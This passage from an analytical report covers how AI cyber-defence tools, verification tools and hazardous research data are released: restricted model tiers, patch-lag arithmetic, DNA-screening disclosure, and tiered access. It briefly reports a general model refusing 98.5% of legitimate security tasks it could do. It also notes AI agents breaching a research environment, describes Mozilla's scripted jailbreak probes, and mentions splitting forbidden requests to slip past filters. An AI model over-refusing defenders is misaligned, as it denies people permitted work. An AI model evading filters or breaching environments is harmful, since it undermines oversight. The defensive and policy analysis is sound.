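Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, give their most capable security models only to defenders they have approved. Business Standard's *Another AI open letter arrives, but this one is different* reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides Claude Mythos Preview to organisations including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, and that Anthropic has promised to share what it learns. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available, according to TechInformed.

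OpenAI's programme is wider. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that individuals can verify their identity online and companies can request access for a whole team. Approved users get fewer refusals, and those in the highest tiers get models OpenAI has trained for security work. By April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It argued that people outside governments and large organisations need these tools too (Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026)).

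The difference between the tiers is large. In OpenAI's own test of requests for advanced hacking tasks, its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them and a restricted-access version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95%, CyberScoop reports. Much of the gap probably comes from Sol refusing tasks it could do. If so, the figures roughly measure how much a legitimate defender loses by being in the wrong tier.

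Restricting access also reduces privacy, because a provider can only detect misuse if it can see what users do. OpenAI may therefore limit access to its more permissive models for customers who don't want it to keep any of their data. Those customers may include the defenders with the most sensitive information, such as a hospital investigating a breach of its patient records.

Published results for the restricted route are encouraging, though most of them come from the suppliers. OpenAI said in April that its Codex Security tool had contributed to repairing more than 3,000 serious flaws. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* gives some results from public agencies:

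- The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and fixes are available for all four.
- ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects EU institutions, reviewed 27 software projects with several leading models. Maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws and confirmed 95% of them.
- CERT Polska found six flaws in the software of MikroTik's network routers. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska checked that they stopped the attacks it had observed.

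The Polish example is the most informative because it follows the flaws from discovery to a tested fix, though it doesn't show how many owners of MikroTik routers have installed the update. None of these cases shows what the same experts would have found with an open model, so they don't establish whether defenders need the restricted ones.

### How much time restriction buys

On 21 October 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, based on the idea of a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders have better AI than most attackers and can repair their systems before advanced offensive tools spread. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had made a similar argument in an August post, *The Defender's Window*. In the blueprint, OpenAI asks governments to require AI developers, the companies that host models, and the organisations that use them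 to secure the systems they control. It also asks governments to get advanced AI to defenders.

The length of the window depends on how far open models lag behind restricted ones. OpenAI said in August that open-weight models with cyber capabilities were only a few months behind the most advanced models (Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026)). In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute cited a gap of about four to eight months in general ability, which may differ from the gap in hacking skill. OpenAI benefits from a sense of urgency because it sells the tools it urges defenders to use during the window, but people who oppose restrictions give similar estimates of the lag.

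A few months is a long time for some defenders and a short time for others. Suppose a restricted finder discovers a flaw on the first day, the maintainer releases a patch after one month, and attackers get an equally good finder after a lag of L months. If a share s of the remaining copies is updated each month, the share still unpatched when the attackers catch up is:

(1 − s)^(L − 1)

The table compares ordinary office computers, with s at 30%, and equipment that owners rarely update, such as hospital scanners, with s at 5%. Both rates are invented.

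| Lag, L | Office computers still unpatched | Rarely updated equipment still unpatched |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 49% | 90% |
| 6 months | 17% | 77% |
| 12 months | 2% | 57% |

Doubling the lag from three months to six helps the office computers a great deal but the hospital equipment only a little. Faster updating would help the equipment more. If its owners updated 30% of the remaining copies each month, 49% of all copies would still be unpatched after three months, compared with 57% after a year at the slower rate.

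The calculation is optimistic in one way, because attackers can study a patch as soon as it comes out, without waiting for a tool of their own that can find the flaw. It is pessimistic in another, because restricted models keep improving, so their users may stay a few months ahead for as long as open models lag. A company that searches new code before releasing it can then remove flaws that attackers' tools cannot yet find, without customers having to install anything. A short lag is therefore most useful for new software and least useful for old equipment.

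### The case for wide availability

Security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restricting these tools makes people less safe. He published it two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed its breach. He begins with the advantages of defenders, who outnumber attackers, own far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release.

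He adds that defenders have more to gain from AI. A skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional methods, so AI improves its prospects only a little. Defenders are losing, so they have every reason to adopt something new. He cites as evidence AI tools for writing deceptive messages, which have been widely available for several years without transforming crime.

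Saxe wants developers to make hosted models widely available for security work, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. He argues that serious attackers will mostly avoid a monitored service, so opening it to everyone mainly helps defenders. He admits that open weights would give attackers capability that nobody can monitor. He favours releasing them anyway, because otherwise much of the world will run Chinese models on its servers, which he considers a greater danger than misuse by attackers. He also thinks the United States and China would never cooperate closely enough to stop such models from spreading.

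Saxe's argument for hosted models is stronger than his argument for open weights, because a provider can withdraw access if he turns out to be wrong. Even for hosted models, his point about skilled attackers leaves out less skilled ones, who could gain a lot from a tool that finds flaws for them. The slow spread of AI-written deception is also weak evidence about agents that can carry out a whole attack, as OpenAI's agents did within weeks of his post. His argument for open weights depends mostly on a judgement about China, and someone who fears criminals more than Chinese suppliers could accept all his facts and still disagree.

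A further objection is that better models widen a "dual-use gap" between the good they can do for a well-run organisation and the harm they can do to a badly defended one. Suppose 100 organisations each have a 10% chance of a serious breach in a year, so the expected number of breaches is ten. AI then cuts the chance to 4% for the 70 that have security staff and raises it to 20% for the 30 that do not. The expected number of breaches falls to 8.8, but the 30 organisations without security staff are twice as likely to suffer one as before and account for about two-thirds of the expected total.

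Neither route does much for those 30 by itself. Futurum Group notes that running an open model requires processors and skills that Hugging Face had and most corporate security teams lack. TechInformed says hospitals, school districts and water utilities often can't operate restricted models directly either, so OpenAI plans to reach them through companies that manage security for others. Oversight then depends partly on those companies. Banks have far more staff than water utilities, yet Poireault reports that banks with access to the best models have told the security company Chainguard they are finding flaws they are not equipped to fix.

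Some recent efforts aim to ease this shortage. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. IBM and Red Hat supply digitally signed patches for open-source software through their Lightwell project, and in July the US government announced a clearinghouse to receive reports of flaws and coordinate repairs. It is too early to judge any of these by results. But help with testing and installing patches would be useful whether flaw-finding tools are open or restricted, and it would help attackers very little.

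### Tools that prove flaws absent

Vulnerability finders can detect flaws in a program but can't show that it has none, which is the aim of formal verification. An engineer writes a specification, which states exactly what the program must or must never do, and a proof that the program meets it. A small program called a checker then verifies every step of the proof.

Suppose a program stores ten items, numbered 0 to 9, and lets a user ask for item i. To stop users from reading other parts of memory, the program first checks that i is less than 10. A tester who tries 3, 9, 10 and 500 will see the right behaviour each time. But i could be −1, which passes the check and lies outside the list. If i is a 64-bit number, it has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and trying them all at a billion a second would take almost 600 years. A proof covers them all at once. It must show that 0 ≤ i ≤ 9, which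 does not follow from i < 10 alone, so the proof fails until the programmer adds a check that i is at least 0.

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core whose proof was completed in 2009. It has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 years of combined work. In a later trial sponsored by DARPA, professional hackers started with control of one of the less important programs on an unmanned helicopter that used seL4, but they could not reach the flight controls from there.

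A proof is only as reliable as its specification and assumptions. In 2017 researchers at the University of Washington found 16 bugs in three verified systems. All were outside the parts that the proofs covered, and they came from mistaken assumptions about other software, incomplete specifications and faults in the verification tools. A proof also can't stop an attacker from using a password that an employee has given away.

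Formal verification has stayed rare because proofs take so much work to write, and AI could reduce that work. A language model can propose a proof, and nobody needs to trust it because a proof checker will reject it if it is wrong. ARIA, the British research funder, built its Safeguarded AI programme around this idea. Experts would write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid and a specification of what must never happen to it. An AI system would then propose a way of running the grid and a proof that, within the model, this method meets the specification.

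ARIA first planned to develop the mathematical tools in one part of the programme and have a separate organisation, with its own governance, do the machine-learning research. This separation made sense if the research could produce a powerful AI system that was itself dangerous. ARIA later moved £18 million from the machine-learning work into an open-source toolkit for assurance, which is software that helps people specify and prove what a system will do. The change puts more of the money into the work with the stronger case for being safe to share, and leaves the development of powerful models to others.

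### Whether proof tools are purely defensive

Formal verification protects anyone who uses it, including criminals. Researchers have sometimes recovered ransomware victims' files by finding mistakes in the criminals' encryption, and in 2020 French and Dutch police arrested many drug traffickers after breaking into EncroChat, a phone network the traffickers thought was secure. Criminals who used verified software would make fewer such mistakes. An army can also use verification to protect its weapons, as the helicopter trial showed, so these tools are dual-use under the export-law definition.

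Open tools for proving programs correct probably add little harm for now. Criminals can already download excellent encryption software, and their mistakes are usually in how they use it. Few gangs would spend years proving a program correct when they expect to replace it within months. AI may make proofs take much less work, and then more criminals could use them. Defenders would benefit too, and they have far more software to protect.

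Some verification tools can also contribute to harm more directly, because they find flaws. When a program fails to meet its specification, many of these tools return a counterexample, an input that makes the program misbehave, such as i = −1 in the earlier example. The program's owner needs the counterexample to fix the flaw, but an attacker who ran the tool on someone else's program could use it to break in. Security researchers have built automatic exploit generators on the same kind of logic-solving software that verification relies on.

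Proof checkers can also raise the general capability of AI systems. Because a checker accepts only valid proofs, developers can train a model to reason by rewarding it for proofs that pass, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaProof, its system for solving mathematical problems. This reward is hard to cheat, so a checker is more useful for such training than almost any guard model. But good checkers have been free for decades, so releasing another adds little to AI capabilities.

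These tools are therefore not purely defensive, but most of the possible harm comes from particular parts. A checker, a finished proof and a library of specifications give an attacker almost nothing beyond what is already public. A program that searches other people's code for counterexamples needs the same care as a vulnerability finder, even when its developer calls it a verification tool.

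## Releasing a tool in part

A developer who thinks a safety tool is too risky to publish in full can often publish most of it. The maker of a verification tool, for example, could withhold only the search for counterexamples. The developer can also choose who gets each part, and when.

### Six forms of release

The table runs from the most open form to the most closed.

| Form | What it protects | What it costs | Can the developer undo it? |
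|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Users' independence from the supplier | All control over misuse | No |
| Open code with private data or keys | The part that would help an attacker most | Outsiders cannot fully check or rebuild the tool | Not for the code |
| Delayed release after a fix | Systems that are still vulnerable | Defenders outside the circle get no warning | Only before publication |
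| Hosted access | The weights, and the ability to notice misuse | Users' privacy and independence | Yes |
| Access for verified users | Sensitive material, from people who fail the checks | Paperwork, delay and wrongful refusals | Yes for a hosted tool, no for downloaded files |
| No release | Everything, unless it leaks | Outside testing, and any benefit to other people | Yes, by publishing later |

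Full release suits tools that are almost no use to attackers, such as the Safetensors file format. Releasing the code but keeping something private works best when the private part is small and replaceable, such as a watermark key. It works less well when the private part is training data, because outsiders cannot find out why the tool fails.

Delayed release depends on a fix. Until one is ready, everyone without early access remains exposed without knowing it. If no fix exists, nothing determines when the delay should end.

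Hosted access leaves users dependent on a supplier who may shut the service, as Twitter did to Smyte's customers.

Access for verified users can be strict or loose. ICPSR, a social-science data archive at the University of Michigan, lets approved researchers analyse some confidential data on a virtual machine from which they cannot copy or email files. Its staff review any output before the researcher receives it. For about 50 highly sensitive studies, researchers have to travel to Ann Arbor and work in a room where laptops are not allowed. These restrictions protect the data much better than a signed promise does. The owner of a hazardous test set could do something similar by running the test for other people and returning only the score.

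When the evidence is unclear, developers have reason to start with a restricted release and loosen the restrictions later, because nobody can recall published files. But defenders go without the tool in the meantime, and a restriction may outlast its purpose unless somebody has to review it by a set date.

### How researchers published a flaw in DNA screening

In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Tessa Alexanian and colleagues at Microsoft and several partner organisations published a study in *Science* reporting a weakness in DNA screening. Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, whose software checks each order against known toxins and pathogens. The researchers combined a delay, an open article and verified access when they reported the weakness.

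Eric Horvitz, who led the project, explains in Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* that he and Wittmann began by asking whether somebody could use AI protein-design tools to redesign a toxic protein so that it kept its structure, and perhaps its function, but escaped screening. They also asked whether they could work quickly and quietly with the people responsible for the screening software to fix it.

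The answer to both questions was yes. The Tech (2025) reports that virtually all of the sequences passed the screening in an early test with variants of the toxin ricin. The larger study used about 76,000 computer designs based on 72 proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Schneier's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race* quotes a press report that, before the update, two of the four screening tools did well, one had mixed results and one let most of the designs through.

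*Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a review of such tests, reports that the updated software flagged 97% of the AI-designed variants. Horvitz writes in *The Paraphrase Project* that the improvement applied to the designs more likely to keep the original protein's function. About 3% would still get through, although nobody made the proteins and some or all of them might not work.

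There are other reasons to think the immediate danger was small, although one successful attempt to make a malicious protein could be catastrophic. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory study with harmless proteins, which suggested that the design tools may not be good enough to make proteins that both work and escape the updated software. According to Science News, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA supplier, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins.

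When Horvitz and Wittmann brought their first results to a workshop in October 2023, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute the paper, according to The Tech. The team spent ten months working in confidence with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and officials, and delayed public disclosure until suppliers had widely adopted the fix. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, their rule was to tell anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because such a person was already close to the problem. Microsoft also lists a preprint from December 2024, so the journal article was not the first public account.

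Even after the fix, a full description of the methods could have helped somebody repeat the work for a bad purpose. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted the team to publish everything so that other researchers could reproduce the results and build on them, while others urged restraint. The team published the article but placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit.

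IBBIS holds the restricted material in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data to the most critical software. A researcher requesting access must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and approved users sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

The arrangement also allows IBBIS to declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. An endowment from the team pays for storage and review. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access for dangerous information.

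The tiers probably protect less than they seem to. The design tools were open-source before the study began, so a skilled person could repeat much of the work without asking IBBIS. The tiers withhold the finished designs and software, which could save an attacker much trial and error. They also burden honest researchers, who need permission to check the results. The size of this burden is unclear because Microsoft's account does not include how many people apply, how long they wait or how many the committee refuses.

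In 2026, the same team, Wittmann and colleagues, gave the screening tools a harder test. Two did well without changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The team concluded that the updated tools work against widely used design software, but they expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design software improves. They again placed their supplementary data with IBBIS. The article identifies the tools' suppliers only by number, so attackers can't tell which tool is weakest, but DNA companies can't tell which is best either.

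### Public tests and paid early warning

Mozilla gives away an AI security scanner and charges for early access to some of its tests. Its AI security team, 0DIN, released the scanner in 2026. It attacks an AI system with scripted prompts, called probes, and measures how often they succeed. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* describes the free version, which is built on NVIDIA's Garak and has 179 community probes. Mozilla added six more from 0DIN's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding new ways to manipulate AI systems. Customers of a managed edition also get nearly 500 probes that Mozilla has not yet made public.

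The delay makes sense for safety, because publishing a probe that still works would give a ready-made attack to anyone who wanted to misuse the systems it works on. But Mozilla also sells these probes as advance notice of new techniques, and that notice loses most of its value once they are published.

While a weakness remains unrepaired, safety and sales are both reasons to withhold the probe that tests for it. Once developers have repaired it, publishing the probe promptly is better for safety because everyone can check their own systems, but withholding it still helps sales. Mozilla promises to add probes to the free library as it discloses new vulnerabilities, but gives no timetable. A fixed limit, like the 90 days that many security researchers allow before they publish a software flaw, would make it easier to tell whether a probe was being withheld for safety or for sales.

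Such limits do not fit AI models perfectly. Developers can usually patch a software flaw, but they may never completely block a way of manipulating a model. Waiting for a complete fix could mean never publishing.

The arrangement has merit despite its commercial motive. Sales can help fund the bounties for finding the weaknesses, and a free scanner with 185 probes is more than most small companies would build for themselves. But the companies least able to pay are the last to learn about the weaknesses. Mozilla's free security assessments for organisations that use AI may help, though Mozilla does not say whether they include the undisclosed probes.

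### Structured access, verified users and tiers of openness

Toby Shevlane's 2022 paper *Structured Access* gave controlled forms of release a common name. The developer lets people use the software through an interface that the developer controls, instead of giving them a copy. Shevlane distinguished controls on how people use a system from controls that stop them modifying or copying it. The two support each other, since somebody with a private copy can ignore a limit on requests.

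OpenAI offered GPT-3 through such an interface in 2020, and companies now usually sell access to closed models this way. But a developer cannot learn from the interface alone who is asking or why, which is why commercial models refused requests from Hugging Face's investigators. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues that attackers can also get past filters that check only a request's wording by splitting a forbidden request into several ordinary questions.

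Wybitul's remedy is to combine the content of an answer with verified facts about the user. A developer would:

1. sort sensitive subjects into categories by field and risk, with help from experts;
2. decide what proof of identity or training each category requires;
3. classify the model's answers as it produces them;
4. refuse users who lack the proof and tell them how to get it, or in doubtful cases keep a fuller record and review the answer first.

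A basic identity check would cost less than $2 per user. Access to the riskiest categories would require existing professional certificates, such as those for handling dangerous pathogens. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, or 8,500 a day on a service that handles a million.

The proposal is most convincing for requests that developers already refuse. Honest users lose nothing, because they can ignore the new option and accept the refusal as before. Safety need not suffer either if the checks keep out nearly all attackers, but that is a demanding condition when one wrongly approved user could do great harm. The argument is weaker for questions that models now answer freely, because honest users would have to prove who they are to get answers they can already get.

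Wybitul calls this only a high-level proposal, and nobody had tested his methods for sorting answers into risk categories when he published it. OpenAI put the simpler part of the idea into practice by giving verified defenders access to restricted cyber models that refuse less.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of access to downloadable model weights. Developers would continue to release most models openly. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

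Their precedents are dbGaP, an American archive of genetic data, and UK Biobank, both of which give data only to approved researchers. These archives show that institutions can run such checks for years. But genetic records are probably of little use to most criminals, who would have a much stronger reason to steal a powerful hacking model.

Nobody has yet tried the whole scheme on AI models. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding which models are safe to release, so one company may withhold a model as too dangerous while another gives away a similar one. Anyone the first company refuses can then download the second company's model. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* suggests a narrower start, with governments and research funders restricting only a small set of pathogen data that poses particular risks when people train AI on it.

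### A worked release decision

Suppose a non-profit has built a guard model for chatbots in schools and libraries, along with a test set to measure how well such safeguards work. The guard contains two separate classifiers, one for harassment and fraud and one for requests for help with chemical weapons. The test set covers the same subjects, and its chemistry section includes reference answers so that testers can tell whether a chatbot's reply is really dangerous.

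The table puts the five questions about reversal, evasion, re-aiming, capability and disclosure to each part.

| Part | Reverse | Evade | Re-aim | Capability | Disclose | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs the guard and scores the tests | No | Slightly | With retraining | No | No | Full release |
| Weights, harassment and fraud | Slightly | Yes | With retraining | No | No | Full release |
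| Weights, chemistry | Slightly | Yes | With retraining | No | Possibly, if it has memorised examples | Hosted, with yes-or-no answers |
| Data, harassment and fraud | Yes, by swapping labels | Slightly | Slightly | No | Personal details | Full release without names, except for some private test questions |
| Data, chemistry questions | Slightly | Yes | No | No | Slightly | Verified users |
| Data, chemistry answers | Yes | No | No | Yes, in a dangerous field | Yes | No release |
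| Thresholds | No | Yes | No | No | No | Publish the defaults, keep live settings private |
| Findings | No | Until repaired | No | No | Until repaired | Summary at once, details after repair |

The two sets of weights get almost the same answers but need different forms of release, because a miss does far more harm in chemistry. Suppose 2,000 organisations would each avoid $10,000 in losses by using the harassment and fraud classifier, but 500 of them could not use a hosted version because they may not send children's messages to an outside company. Offering only a hosted version would then cost defenders $5 million. If 1,000 abusers could each do $1,000 of damage, full release would cost at most $1 million, so it is the better choice.

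For the chemistry classifier, suppose that hosting shuts out 100 organisations, which lose a total of $1 million. With five attackers and a loss of $10 billion from each successful attack, full release is worthwhile only if it raises each attacker's chance of success by less than 0.002 percentage points compared with hosting. No practical experiment could show that the increase is that small. The figures are invented, but the two cases differ so much that better figures would probably not change the decision.

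Keeping the chemistry answers private makes more work for the non-profit, which has to score other people's results itself. Outsiders also cannot check the answers for mistakes, so a second group of experts should review them. The findings are easier to release in part. Platforms need the overall miss rate immediately to decide how far to rely on the guard, but they do not need examples of the messages that got through. The non-profit can publish those examples once it has retrained the model, or by a set date if retraining takes too long.

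The parts also need checking together. Somebody could send thousands of messages to the hosted chemistry classifier, record its answers and use the published code to train a copy. Query limits and closer checks on the heaviest users would slow this down. The chemistry questions would be good material for training such a copy, which is another reason to give them only to verified users.

### Objections to tiering

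Whoever runs the tiers decides who counts as a defender. A company that sells a tool could refuse access to a competitor, or to a critic who wants to publish its faults. An independent gatekeeper reduces this danger, but few are completely independent. Microsoft's team endowed the programme at IBBIS, and Alexanian, who co-wrote the study, works there. These ties do not make IBBIS's decisions unfair, but a researcher who wanted to challenge the study would have to ask Alexanian's employer for the data. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and appeals heard by somebody else would help.

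Checks also shut out people who don't belong to an institution. IBBIS asks applicants for an affiliation, which an independent researcher may not have. Wybitul accepts that certificates unavailable in some countries would exclude legitimate researchers, and suggests that developers review such cases by hand. He also warns that linking real names to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. A human-rights group that studies government spyware might go without a tool rather than give its members' names.

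When attackers are rare, even a fairly accurate check on applicants refuses many more honest people than attackers. Suppose 1,000 people apply, five of them mean harm, and the check rejects 80% of the attackers and 10% of everyone else. It stops four attackers and turns away about 100 honest applicants. Refusing that many honest people would be unreasonable for access to a spam filter, but it might be acceptable for data that could contribute to a catastrophe, though one attacker still gets in.

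Attackers can also steal credentials or invent them. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a test in which most DNA suppliers filled a sensitive order from a fictitious organisation. A gatekeeper who only collects names and affiliations may therefore inconvenience honest applicants without stopping someone determined to lie.

A single leak can defeat a restriction on downloads. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Admitting more users makes access fairer but also makes a leak more likely. If each user has a 0.5% chance of leaking a file in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 20 users and 63% with 200.

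Hosted access avoids much of this problem. Someone who steals a password can use the service but cannot simply download the weights, and the company can close the account. ICPSR's secure machines give data similar protection. A leak also does less harm once defenders have had time to prepare. If the IBBIS files leaked now, suppliers with the updated screening software would still catch most of the designs. The objection is strongest when a developer gives many people copies of something that will stay dangerous for years, such as the answers in the chemistry test. A developer who cannot offer a secure place to work with such material would do better not to release it.
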